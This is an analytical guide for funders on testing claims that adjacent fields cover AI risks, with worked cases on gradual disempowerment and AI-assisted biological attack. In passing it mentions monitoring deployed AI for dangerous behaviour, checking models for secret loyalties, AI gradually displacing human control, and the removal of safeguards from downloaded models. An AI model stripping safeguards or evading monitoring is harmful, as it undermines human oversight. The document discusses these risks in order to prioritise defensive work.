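These figures imply that every organisation with two causes had AI as one of them, and that together they received about $2.5 million. How the analyst splits this money changes the estimate for AI by only 4% either way, but for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity, the high estimate is almost ten times the low one. A reviewer interested in a small cause should contact the few organisations with two causes and ask what their grants paid for.

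The breakdown shows that the fund gave about 86% of its money to AI, but not which AI risks the money addressed. Grants for multi-agent risks and for interpretability both count as "AI". The fund's recommenders may not have compared all the risks either. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) describes relying on heuristics because there was no way to investigate every promising application seriously, even when working well beyond the required hours. A risk can therefore go unfunded because nobody had time to read the applications that address it.

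### What funders of democracy and rights see

Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) mapped the field of AI and democracy for the Packard Foundation, an American funder. For *AI and Democracy*, they interviewed 40 funders, researchers, advocates and technologists in summer and autumn 2025. An appendix lists organisations, mostly American, that work in the field.

Their interviewees described a risk close to this guide's running example. They worried that AI could displace workers for a long time, and that people without economic independence would also lose political influence. But many said their own field lacks basic evidence on displacement, because companies supply most of the data and credible independent figures are unavailable.

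Shevin and colleagues found the field of AI and democracy hard to define. Some interviewees used "democracy" to mean voting rights and others included dignity at work, while "AI" could mean a set of tools or a whole industry. With definitions this broad, almost any social project could count as part of the field. Participants wanted a shared vocabulary, shared resources such as mailing lists, and meetings between experts who don't usually work together. A field that still needs these has probably not divided the risks among its members, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that someone in it has taken responsibility for each one.

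The section "A Missing Middle" recommends bridging different views about AI risks by having funders of near-term and long-term work cooperate where both want regulation, and focus on shared solutions instead of arguing about which harms matter most. A reviewer could therefore count some work towards both kinds of risk, even if its supporters cared about only one. For example, a rule that requires independent audits of AI systems might reduce discrimination now and help detect dangerous behaviour later.

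The report also helps in judging whether older institutions can cope. Stricter enforcement of civil rights and competition law may be enough if AI mainly speeds up discrimination or monopoly behaviour, but governments may need new forms of oversight if it makes new things possible, such as persuasion on a huge scale or coordination between autonomous systems. A claim that regulators have a risk covered is therefore more plausible when the risk is an old one that AI has intensified.

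The interviews included few people from AI safety. Of the 40 participants, only Ajeya Cotra, then at Coefficient Giving, represented a funder in Manifund's table. Shevin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't speak to venture capitalists or to people who want to accelerate AI, and that few participants were aligned with the current US administration. No participant was listed as affiliated with a trade union or an economics research group, although labour was one of the report's main subjects.

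Some participants also depend on others for funding. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation took part, as did two people from Data & Society, which MacArthur funds. The authors disclose that two of them work at Packard and that the third used to work at Ford and sits on the board of TechTonic Justice, which also had someone among the 40. These links are normal in a small field, but they make it harder to tell whether a widely shared view reflects independent judgements. Because the report doesn't attribute quotations, readers can't check whether a statement about gaps came from a funder or from someone who hoped to be paid to fill them.

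The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) covers similar work in Europe. The Fund pools money from 14 foundations and was supporting 30 organisations at the time. Its staff surveyed those organisations and used public information to research 32 foundations. Julia Reinhardt interviewed 11 other foundations that were not members of the Fund. Another interview, with a programme manager at MacArthur, covered American funding.

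The Fund acknowledges that its survey missed a much larger group of organisations that wanted to work on AI but had no grant from it. Taking part was voluntary, and the Fund didn't ask for financial information in a fixed format, so even its grantees' figures are hard to compare. The survey can show what those grantees need, but not how much European charities as a whole do about a risk.

The interviews with outside foundations are more useful for that purpose. Few of these foundations used the term "artificial intelligence" in their programmes, and most described their work as supporting democracy, so searching their websites for "AI" would miss some relevant grants. Fondation de France, an umbrella body for more than 900 foundations, had found about 23 members that already worked on digital transformation or might be relevant to it. A list of AI funders would not have shown this.

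The review also found signs that this work might not last. About two-thirds of the Fund's grantees also received money from at least one of its member foundations, and they relied heavily on three members, Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Some grantees were established environmental, health or migration groups with secure finances, but many grantees expected to cut or stop their AI work without another grant. An organisation's financial security is therefore poor evidence that it will keep working on a particular risk.

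The Fund's description of AI safety money is less reliable. It complains of a "flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism" and describes the Future of Life Institute as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation. McAleese lists a $10 million donation from Musk to the institute in 2015 and a much larger one, $665 million in cryptocurrency, from another source in 2021. The Fund may well be right that policymakers mistake the institute's views for those of civil society, but its error about the institute's funding is a reason to be careful when one community describes another. The review also dates from June 2023, before Humanity AI and most of the current AI safety money.

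### Lists of missing projects

Some maps are meant to find work that nobody is doing. Michael Dickens wrote one for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had asked him to review the whole field of AI safety and governance. The review mentions 34 areas and 77 organisations, but Dickens had only three months and soon narrowed his search to advocacy about the risk of extinction from AI and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals.

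Dickens preferred advocacy to research because he thought it was much more neglected, though he writes that he did not seriously try to measure how much work goes into each. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that three people do AI governance research for every one who does advocacy. Applying that ratio to McAleese's 500 non-technical staff gives about 125 advocates and 375 researchers. Adding 600 technical researchers, there would be about 13% as many advocates as researchers. According to the review's summary, advocacy receives less than 10% as much funding as research. The two figures are roughly consistent, though both are rough.

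Dickens lists the organisations already working on each project he recommends. He names seven that talk to policymakers about extinction risk, and notes that some of them have at most one full-time equivalent on this work. He names three that draft laws on extinction risk, one of them mostly defunct. Someone who has drafted AI bills told him that few others do it.

Dickens's lists provide a better check than the other lists of gaps, because readers can see who is on each one and suggest missing names. But they consist mostly of nonprofits that share his concern. He concluded that legislators had written most of the AI safety bills he looked at in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, yet his list of people who draft legislation leaves them out. Their bills may be too weak for his purposes, but that would be a judgment about the bills' content, which would require reading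 them.

Dickens also set aside several risks, including gradual disempowerment, that he thought were *more* neglected than misalignment. He reasoned that advanced AI may arrive soon, and that if it can help people solve these problems, there is little benefit in starting now, while if it can't, there is little hope of solving them in time. He admits that the decision deserved more thought than he gave it. The absence of gradual disempowerment from his recommendations is not evidence that another field covers it.

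Coefficient Giving finds gaps through its own grantmaking. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025), who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, writes that Coefficient and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to fund. Examples include tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in real use, a better system for reporting AI incidents, and technology for checking compliance with international AI treaties. lukeprog adds in a footnote that some of this work is under way, but not at the scale or quality needed.

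A lack of applications is weak evidence that nobody is doing the work. A defence laboratory developing ways to verify treaties would have no reason to apply to Coefficient if its government already paid for the research, and a company that sells secure computing would probably look for investors instead. A reader commenting on the post asked what research had shown that monitoring and incident reporting were gaps. To answer, someone would have to look for projects at organisations that don't apply to Coefficient.

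In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a public call for founders of new AI safety organisations. The *Project Tailwind* home page advertises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". But in the list of ideas, *Build something important*, inclusion means only that a grantmaker has endorsed the idea and Coefficient wants to fund more work on the problem, not that nobody is working on it.

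The two statements are compatible if "own" means "have clear responsibility for". Coefficient compares AI with aviation, which has authorities that certify aircraft and investigators who examine accidents. Hundreds of people could study AI accidents without any of them having the duty or power to investigate one. But a reader who sees only the slogan could easily think nobody is doing anything.

Coefficient Giving leaves part of the check to applicants. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it strongly recommends that founders talk to people who might already be working on the problem, and suggests using the first stage of funding for this. That stage provides $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, enough for a thorough search. Founders have an incentive to conclude that the world needs their organisation, but Coefficient weakens this incentive by inviting them to propose a new team at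 an existing organisation instead.

Readers can't tell from the call which other risks Coefficient considers covered. Coefficient's system automatically filters out proposals that are not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, so a grantmaker might never see an economist's good plan for ordinary unemployment. The list also reflects the limited time of a small staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Someone with that workload can't survey labour economics or arms control before endorsing each idea.

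### Using the maps to test a coverage claim

| Map | Does it look beyond its own community? | What it can help a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's overview | Only through rough estimates for companies and universities | How AI safety funding has grown |
| Manifund's Bulletin | In passing | Which safety funders to ask about a risk |
| Breakdown of the Survival and Flourishing Fund | No | How one fund divides its money between broad causes |
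| Packard's report | Yes, but with one AI safety funder among 40 interviewees | Whether people working on democracy have noticed a risk, and whom to contact |
| European review | Yes, through foundation interviews, but not in its grantee survey | How European foundations described this work in 2023 |
| Dickens's review | Mostly within two subjects | Which nonprofits campaign on extinction risk |
| Project Tailwind | It asks founders to do so | What Coefficient wants to fund |

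None of these maps is enough to confirm that another field has a risk covered. They mostly record resources and attention, and none of the mapmakers systematically read the work they counted to see whether it reduces a particular risk. The Packard and European maps are still useful for refuting a claim that a field covers a risk, because they include people from the field that is supposed to be doing the work. If those people say they have no data and may have to stop, a funder should hesitate to rely on that field.

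The categories can also lead everyone to overlook a risk. McAleese left out the labour market because he expected others to deal with it. Dickens left out gradual disempowerment because he doubted that anyone could deal with it in time. Packard's interviewees worried about job loss and political power but wanted better evidence. A reader of all three could assume that economists were working on these risks, but none of the three surveyed economists.

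Categories can hide relevant work too. Coefficient has renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. This looks like AI safety money in a funding total, but Epoch is adding programmes on the economics of AI, so part of it may help economists measure job loss. The OpenAI Foundation is separating its work on the economy from its AI resilience programme, and Manifund counts only the resilience programme. The same study could therefore be included in the AI safety total or left out, depending on who paid for it.

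Agreement between funders is weaker evidence when their money comes from the same people. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient, and he also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and part of the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn provides the other $34 million of that main round and also donates to Lightcone Commons. The funds use different people to assess applications, so the donors' views don't fully determine the decisions. Still, if all three funds pass over a risk, a reviewer should not count this as three independent judgements that other fields cover it.

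Funders may also have a financial interest in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, which could make it reluctant to describe the company's behaviour as an unsolved problem. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, his wife and co-funder, held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500 million. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they moved it to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. Coefficient and their foundation now give away, by default, the shares they receive when they invest in AI companies. None of this shows that a financial interest has changed any funder's map. A reviewer can guard against such influence by comparing maps from funders with different interests, such as the Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

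These interests also affect how long the money will last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is tied to AI, so a crash in AI companies could shrink several safety funds at once. The European grantees had a similar problem with their three main foundations. A claim that a field will handle a risk for the next five years should therefore cover what would happen if the field's largest donor left.

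lukeprog wants better incident reporting and tools for monitoring AI in real use, while Packard's interviewees want independent measurement of AI's harms. Two communities with different donors and priorities have identified closely related gaps, so the two lists together are better evidence than either alone, even though one Coefficient employee took part in Packard's interviews. The next step would be to ask the organisations in Packard's appendix what they already measure, and show their answers to the grantmakers who believe the work is missing.

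## Two risks checked from start to finish

Checking money, papers, people, policy and content shows that economics and political science cover some parts of gradual disempowerment much better than others. The same is true of how biosecurity and public health cover AI-assisted biological attack. People who set priorities in AI safety can easily leave both risks to these fields, which are large and have their own journals, budgets and government offices.

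### Gradual disempowerment and its parts

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human labour and judgement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. In its account, large institutions serve people tolerably well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so the economy could not run for long without workers or customers.

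If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both restraints weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and workers who expect AI to replace them stop investing in skills. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying for laws that make it easier. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

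A funder who wants to test whether economists and political scientists have this covered should split the risk into parts, because different people work on each:

- Near-term job loss, in which AI puts many people out of work but most others keep their jobs.
- Income without work, in which AI does most paid work and people need another way to get money.
- Influence without work, in which governments and companies no longer need people, and people have to keep some say over them anyway.

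Kulveit and colleagues also worry about AI taking over the making of culture, including art, news and companionship. Economists don't claim to cover this part of the risk, so it would need a separate check with psychologists and media scholars.

### Money for jobs, income and influence

Two funders with ties to AI companies have pledged $450 million for work on AI and the economy. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba commit an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation to three areas: measuring AI's effects, helping workers through disruption, and finding new ways to share income after advanced AI. An equal split would give the third area about $83 million. They write that the help for workers is not designed for a world in which automation accelerates or wages make up a much smaller share of income. The foundation therefore treats near-term job loss and income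 without work as separate problems, and a reviewer should do the same.

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) divides another $200 million among five priorities. Three of them (workplace design, retraining and public investment) are mostly about keeping people in work or finding them new jobs. The fourth, income support, includes reforms to unemployment insurance and long trials of unconditional income for people who may not work again for years. The fifth covers ways to give people a stake in AI-driven growth, such as capital accounts or dividends, and research on who would really bear the taxes that might pay for them. If every priority got $40 million and half of the income support money went to the long trials, Anthropic would spend about $60 million on research into income without work.

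On these assumptions, the two pledges include about $143 million for income without work, just under a third of the total. Very little seems meant to protect people's political influence. The OpenAI Foundation wants to give citizens a voice in the institutions that shape economic change, and Anthropic wants its income trials to record civic participation. Those trials could provide useful evidence on whether people with a guaranteed income vote more often, but they wouldn't show how people could keep their votes meaningful once a government no longer needs their taxes.

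Work on influence has had much less dedicated funding. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though some private funding was also available (*Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours profile, 2025). In power concentration, a small group of people gains control, whereas in gradual disempowerment almost everyone may lose it. Much of the work would still help with both.

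The $143 million is a pledge, so a reviewer shouldn't yet record it as research. Anthropic mostly wants to fund projects of $5 million to $30 million, so the whole fund may pay for only 7 to 40 projects. It won't directly fund anything under $1 million or accept proposals from individuals. These terms suit an economist with a large field trial much better than a political theorist who needs a year's salary. Neither funder is likely to be the natural source of money for research on limiting AI companies' political influence.

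Near-term job loss has more conventional support. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funds studies of how AI affects loan officers at East African banks, job seekers in Sierra Leone and American drivers who compete with autonomous taxis. Five leading economists helped choose the projects, and the reviewers included Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT. Coverage by an adjacent field should look like this, with experts in the subject choosing studies of the specific harm.

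### Papers on AI by economists and political scientists

A search for economics papers about AI returns many that have little to do with jobs or power. RePEc, a volunteer-run index of economics research, publishes a regular list called *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 20 July issue had 28 papers, and the first few concern gender bias in financial advice from chatbots, attitudes to risk, discrimination, universities' struggle to keep AI researchers, and open-source software. The 13 July issue had 26, with papers on pricing algorithms and flattery by chatbots near the top.

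Two June issues add another 31 papers. The 22 titles at the top of the four lists include one on how generative AI changes demand for labour and one on pay for digital skills. About a third concern using AI as a research tool, such as the papers on classifying survey answers listed first in RePEc's 15 June issue. None of the 22 titles mentions an economy without paid work or people losing political influence.

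That is weak evidence that none of the 85 papers cover those subjects. Even if the 22 titles were a random sample, as many as nine of the other 63 papers could cover them. But the lists do show that a raw count would be badly misleading, because a reviewer who saw 85 new AI papers in about five weeks could easily conclude that economists were doing a lot of work on the risk.

Economists outside universities may be doing more. The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) reports that most academic economists seem "oddly uninterested" in studying AI's impact, and that the centre of the subject is moving away from universities. A reviewer should also look for reports by economists at AI companies and think tanks, which may not appear in academic indexes.

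Researchers are seriously studying income without work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys economic models of very capable AI, including one by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on the scenario. Other models cover when automating AI research would cause explosive growth, or how much risk to human survival would be worth accepting for faster growth. The forecasts differ so much because the models make different assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it, and whether human work remains a bottleneck.

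*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines how automation is financed. Workers contribute to an economy by working and by saving part of their pay, which helps to finance investment in more machines. An economy can become highly automated while it still needs those savings. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which the income from capital and AI labour is enough to pay for further automation. This matters for disempowerment because workers remain useful as savers until breakaway, even if the economy needs less of their labour, and then lose that role too. If economists could estimate how close a country was to breakaway, they would have one of the warning signs that Kulveit and colleagues want.

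Many political scientists are writing about AI. Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) announces a volume by more than 50 scholars for the American Political Science Association, with chapters on democracy, elections, national security, public opinion and the labour market. According to the abstract of the volume's opening chapter, *Introduction* (2026), the unprecedented power of a few AI companies is a theme in several chapters.

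But the volume's chapter on democracy, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026), mainly studies institutions that still need people. It examines campaigns, election administration, social movements and deliberation among citizens, and asks which political tasks AI can take over or improve. It therefore covers how AI changes democratic participation, while influence without work is about whether participation will still matter. The chapters on the labour market and on political theory are better places to look for that question, and a reviewer should read both before deciding that political scientists have missed it.

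The literature on gradual disempowerment itself is small and disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites four accounts of it, all from 2025, and criticises the mechanisms in two of them, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that the accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while the economy still needs people, much of the danger goes away. Such criticism is also useful work on the risk, because it can show which mechanisms are worth guarding against.

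### A few dozen people

*Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours' profile of the risk, doesn't estimate how many people work on it. 80,000 Hours describes its research as exploratory and names four organisations where someone might study the problem. One of these, Coefficient Giving, is the charity's largest funder. The list doesn't show how many people study the risk, and none of the four organisations works only on it.

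Hadshar knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on power concentration, fewer of them full-time. If a few dozen means 36 and they spend half their time on it on average, that is 18 full-time equivalents. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* similarly reports around 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, and tens on many other AI risks.

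It isn't clear how many of these few dozen people to count towards gradual disempowerment. A forum post about Hadshar's profile, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, warns that the profile is not a consensus view. People in the field disagree about whether the main danger is a deliberate seizure of power or a slow drift that nobody intends. Someone who works to prevent military coups may do little about the drift.

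Counting the more than 200 economists and AI researchers who signed the July statement on transformative AI would make the headcount look much better, but signing a statement takes minutes. If each of 200 signatories spent 5% of the year on economies that no longer need workers, they would add 10 FTEs. The signatures do show a change of mind. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* reports that Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had long played down fears about AI and jobs, although Acemoglu still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters claim.

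Indirect effort is harder to dismiss. Hadshar points out that many people in governments, courts, universities and charities already work to limit concentrated power in general. Competition lawyers, election officials and investigative journalists may never think about advanced AI, but they could still stop a company or a ministry from gaining too much control early on. They will be less useful later if their methods work only while those in power need other people. A strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work, and Hadshar expects uprisings to fail if AI runs the armed forces. The relevance discount on this work could therefore be small for the next few years and large after that.

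### Bills and proposals

American lawmakers have mostly dealt with how employers use AI on their staff. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* draws on a dataset of three years of state AI bills, in which most of the labour bills limit how employers monitor workers or use AI to make decisions such as hiring and firing. Republican bills focus more on collecting data and planning for changes in the workforce. The essay finds no state or federal bill that both considers the vast job displacement tech leaders warn about and responds with populist measures.

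This doesn't rule out less dramatic bills that plan for mass displacement, or laws in other countries. But it fits with the earlier count of federal documents, none of which covered the devaluation of human effort well. At the agency level, GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes ways for a US government research hub to help policymakers better understand how AI is affecting jobs. That could improve decisions about near-term job loss, but someone would still have to decide what to do with the information.

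The example claim about the loss of most paid work required five detailed proposals and a government that had begun to implement one of them. There are at least five ideas, including capital accounts, dividends from AI companies, public wealth funds, taxes on computing and unconditional income, but it is less certain that five of them are detailed enough. Siddarth and Zaremba describe their task as turning ideas into testable designs, including how to pay for them and who would run them. Norway and Alaska have public funds that could serve as models, but they created those funds to manage oil money. The claim probably fails on the second condition, although a reviewer would have to check more governments than the American one to be sure.

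### Whether existing tools are enough

The best evidence of what economists think should be done is a survey in which Karger and colleagues asked 69 leading economists to judge six policies. About 72% supported retraining, 37% supported a universal basic income, and 14% supported a job guarantee. Nearly 46% opposed a tax on computing. Economists who prefer retraining are in effect endorsing a familiar tool as the right response.

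The economists' own forecasts suggest that retraining would not be enough if AI advanced rapidly. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do almost any household or industrial task. The economists expected labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 in this scenario. They thought retraining would add back one percentage point, less than a third of the fall, and gave it only a 10% chance of being adopted.

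Economists mostly don't expect the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and even in that scenario their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 55%. With unemployment of about 6%, more than half of adults would still have jobs. The 80% range for participation ran from 45.5% to 61%, and even the low end is far from a world without work. The disagreement is about how likely the risk is, so a funder who trusts the economists can give income without work lower priority because it is improbable, but should not record it as covered.

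Five of the six policies dealt with jobs, income or taxes, and the sixth was a large public programme to speed up AI. None was about keeping political influence. Yet the economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, which could greatly affect who controls the government.

Some researchers do connect tax and power. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process. It compares a state funded by AI revenue with one funded by oil, because neither needs its citizens' work and both can neglect them. It concludes that governments should pass the tax soon, while they still have reasons to care about their citizens. The comparison is useful, but the paper makes an important error when it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true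 of the last two. Saudi citizens receive subsidies and public jobs but have little say over their government. Their situation is a better example of relative disempowerment than of poverty, and it suggests that securing people's incomes would not be enough to give them political influence.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* differs on timing, arguing that AI companies should build ways to measure job losses and leave the new social contract to a later political fight, because lasting settlements have come from bargaining between groups with real power. The American New Deal, for instance, followed strikes and pressure from populist movements. The essay's guess is that a serious backlash will begin if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI.

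The two views differ on whether people will still have bargaining power when they need it. If influence fades slowly, voters can wait until the harm is visible and then demand a good settlement. If it fades as quickly as the need for their work, they have to secure their position before then. Pensioners are some evidence that influence fades slowly, since they do little paid work and have considerable influence in most democracies. But they live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and often on their children's. Political scientists could study this question now with data from oil states and ageing societies, and a modest grant might help a lot.

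Each field can also leave the problem to another. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, considers the objection that its proposed "A-corps" would hasten disempowerment. It calls the question of who will gain from automation a hard economic one, and expects the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment to be political. That is reasonable for a paper about liability, but economists may likewise regard the loss of political influence as a subject for political scientists. A funder who asked all three fields could be told by each that another was working on the problem.

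### What economists and political scientists have covered

Economists cover near-term job loss well. Lichtenberg describes a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million American workers in more than 730 occupations. It shows that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* is more sceptical about harm to the young, and notes that recent graduates' unemployment rate rose above the rate for all workers in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Specialists are collecting new data and debating what they mean, so another general study from AI safety would probably add little. Policy is further behind, so a funder might do more good by helping a labour ministry use the research.

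Income without work is partly covered, and the coverage is changing fast. Economists have models and a list of possible policies, and they may soon have large trials, but few have turned the policies into detailed plans. A funder should check what the two large pledges pay for before spending much here, because research funding may no longer be the main shortage in 2027.

No adjacent field seems to cover influence without work. Political scientists are well placed to study it, and the Packard interviews found people who worry about it, but there is little dedicated money, and only a few dozen people work on the closely related risk of power concentration. Some of the measures Hadshar suggests, such as checking AI models for secret loyalty to their makers, also need technical skills that political scientists don't have. Someone could still give this part lower priority for another reason,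 such as believing that advanced AI will help people solve it.

### AI-assisted biological attack and its parts

In an AI-assisted biological attack, an AI system gives attackers expertise that they would otherwise lack. The claim that biosecurity and public health have this covered is more plausible than the one about economists, because a hospital or a vaccine factory can respond to an outbreak whoever caused it. The work divides into three parts:

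- Outbreak defences, such as disease surveillance, vaccines and stockpiles of medicine.
- Screening of DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA check what customers want and who they are.
- Safeguards on AI models, such as tests for dangerous knowledge and refusals to help.

### Budgets for outbreaks

According to 80,000 Hours, engineered pandemics are far more neglected than climate change, which receives over ten times as much investment. This comparison can help a funder choose between the two, but it doesn't show whether pandemics are covered. Less than a tenth of a very large budget might be enough, or the money might be spent on the wrong things.

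American budgets show more clearly what the money is for. For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave $1.015 billion to BARDA (the federal agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and medicines for emergencies), $980 million to the national stockpile of medical supplies, and $825 million to Project BioShield, for a total of $2.82 billion. Only BioShield exists mainly to prepare for deliberate attacks. It received 29% of the total, and part of its money is for chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

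A reviewer who counted only money aimed at deliberate attacks would therefore record at most $825 million, and one who counted only programmes aimed at AI-assisted attacks would record nothing from these lines. Both figures would understate the effective work, because a system that detects an unfamiliar disease early is just as useful if someone made the disease with help from AI. Counting money aimed at deliberate attacks can also overstate effective work, because some of it may buy treatments for a few known agents, which would do nothing against a different one. For outbreak defences, whether a programme can handle an unfamiliar disease matters more than whether it was funded to counter terrorism.

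This makes recent cuts more worrying than their size suggests. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. That is about half of BARDA's annual budget, although the contracts covered more than one year. Scientists can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus quickly, as they did for COVID-19. A reviewer who tracked only BARDA's total appropriation could have missed the change, because an agency can keep its budget while dropping the kind of work that matters most for this risk.

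Private funding is much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, for example, included only about $2.6 million for biosecurity. That amount can't replace a government vaccine programme, but it could pay for a small team to work on DNA screening or to persuade a government to restore what it has cut.

### Papers, people and rules

Counting only the three biorisk papers at the leading machine learning conferences would badly understate the research, because biosecurity experts publish elsewhere. A count of all papers on pandemics would overstate it just as badly, since most would be about natural diseases. A reviewer would have to read a sample to find out how many describe defences that work against an unfamiliar disease.

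The number of people working on the risk also depends on who is counted. Public health departments employ many thousands of people who would respond to a large outbreak. The United Nations unit that supports the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has had only four posts since states agreed to add one at the end of 2022. Neither number is much help in estimating how many people work on AI's part in the risk, because the specialists who test whether models could help an attacker work largely at AI companies and at public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, where staff also study other risks.

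DNA screening shows how quickly a rule can become less dependable. In 2024 the US government published a framework under which researchers with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Anyone who relies on this rule has to check which version is in force and whether anyone enforces it. A rule tied to federal grants also does little about customers without them, who can include the people screening is meant to stop.

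The count of American federal documents on AI adds little here, because two definitions may have been mixed up and because most rules on DNA suppliers don't need to mention AI and so aren't counted. A better test would be to ask a country's suppliers what the law requires of them and when an inspector last checked.

### Who can change the models

Safeguards on AI models differ from the other two parts because biosecurity officials usually can't put them in place themselves. A public health agency can buy vaccines, but it can't control what a chatbot answers. The companies that build the models decide that, within whatever limits regulators set. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

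Biosecurity experts still contribute a great deal because they know which information is dangerous and which is already in textbooks. Without them, a company might block harmless questions from students and miss dangerous ones. But they mainly provide advice and testing, which reduce the risk only if companies act on them. People can also download some models for free, run them on their own computers and remove many of the safeguards. The remaining defence is then to make an attack harder to carry out or less harmful, which again depends on DNA suppliers and public health.

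The parts therefore depend on each other. If screening is weak, the models' safeguards matter more, and if those fail, vaccines and hospitals matter more. A large budget for one part does not fully make up for a gap in another, so comparing total biosecurity spending with spending on AI safeguards can mislead a reviewer.

Outbreak defences are partly covered because they have large institutions and substantial budgets, but after recent cuts a funder should check the programmes for unfamiliar diseases every year. DNA screening appears to be covered because rules and willing suppliers exist, but the American framework has been unsettled and has left out some buyers. The biosecurity field does not cover model safeguards. AI companies and government AI institutes do most of that work, so if people in AI safety left the problem to biosecurity, they would be leaving it to people who partly rely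 on them to solve it.

### How the verdicts compare

| Part of the risk | Verdict | Measure that would mislead if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term job loss | Research covered; policy behind | Bills, which make the field look less active than it is |
| Income without work | Partly covered, with large new pledges | Pledged money, most of which has yet to produce anything |
| Influence without work | Not covered | Numbers of papers and scholars working on "AI and politics" |
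| Outbreak defences | Partly covered, but open to cuts | Money labelled for deliberate attacks, which leaves out defences that work against any outbreak |
| Screening of DNA orders | Appears covered, with gaps | The existence of a rule |
| Safeguards on AI models | Not covered by biosecurity | Total biosecurity spending |

Judging coverage by whether work is labeled "AI" leads to opposite errors for these two risks. Disempowerment looks better covered than it is if we count the many economics papers that have "AI" in the title but nothing to do with that risk. Much of the best protection against an AI-assisted attack comes from work that never mentions AI, so leaving that work out makes the risk look more neglected than it is. Discounting all adjacent work by the same amount would misjudge the coverage of at least one of the two risks.

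Before giving a risk lower priority because another field covers it, a reviewer can check whether that field's usual remedy would still work in the scenario that worries the funder. Outbreak defences often would, because a vaccine works the same way whether or not AI helped the attacker. Labour policy would work in the near term but mostly not in a world without paid work, because retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for.

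Money would have been the most misleading measure overall. It would have put income without work near the top because of two announcements, and biosecurity as a whole far above influence without work. The second ranking is probably right for outbreak defences, but we can't infer anything from it about model safeguards. The headcount for power concentration was much cruder but still led towards the right conclusion, because a few dozen people are too few to cover a problem of that size, even if all their work is excellent.

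A funder with $1 million could use these verdicts to choose between small, specific projects. One would pay political scientists to find out how quickly groups lose influence when a state stops needing their work. Another would pay someone to check which DNA suppliers screen their orders and which buyers the rules leave out. Neither would compete with Anthropic's trials or BARDA's contracts, and either could show within a year or two that a verdict in the table is wrong.
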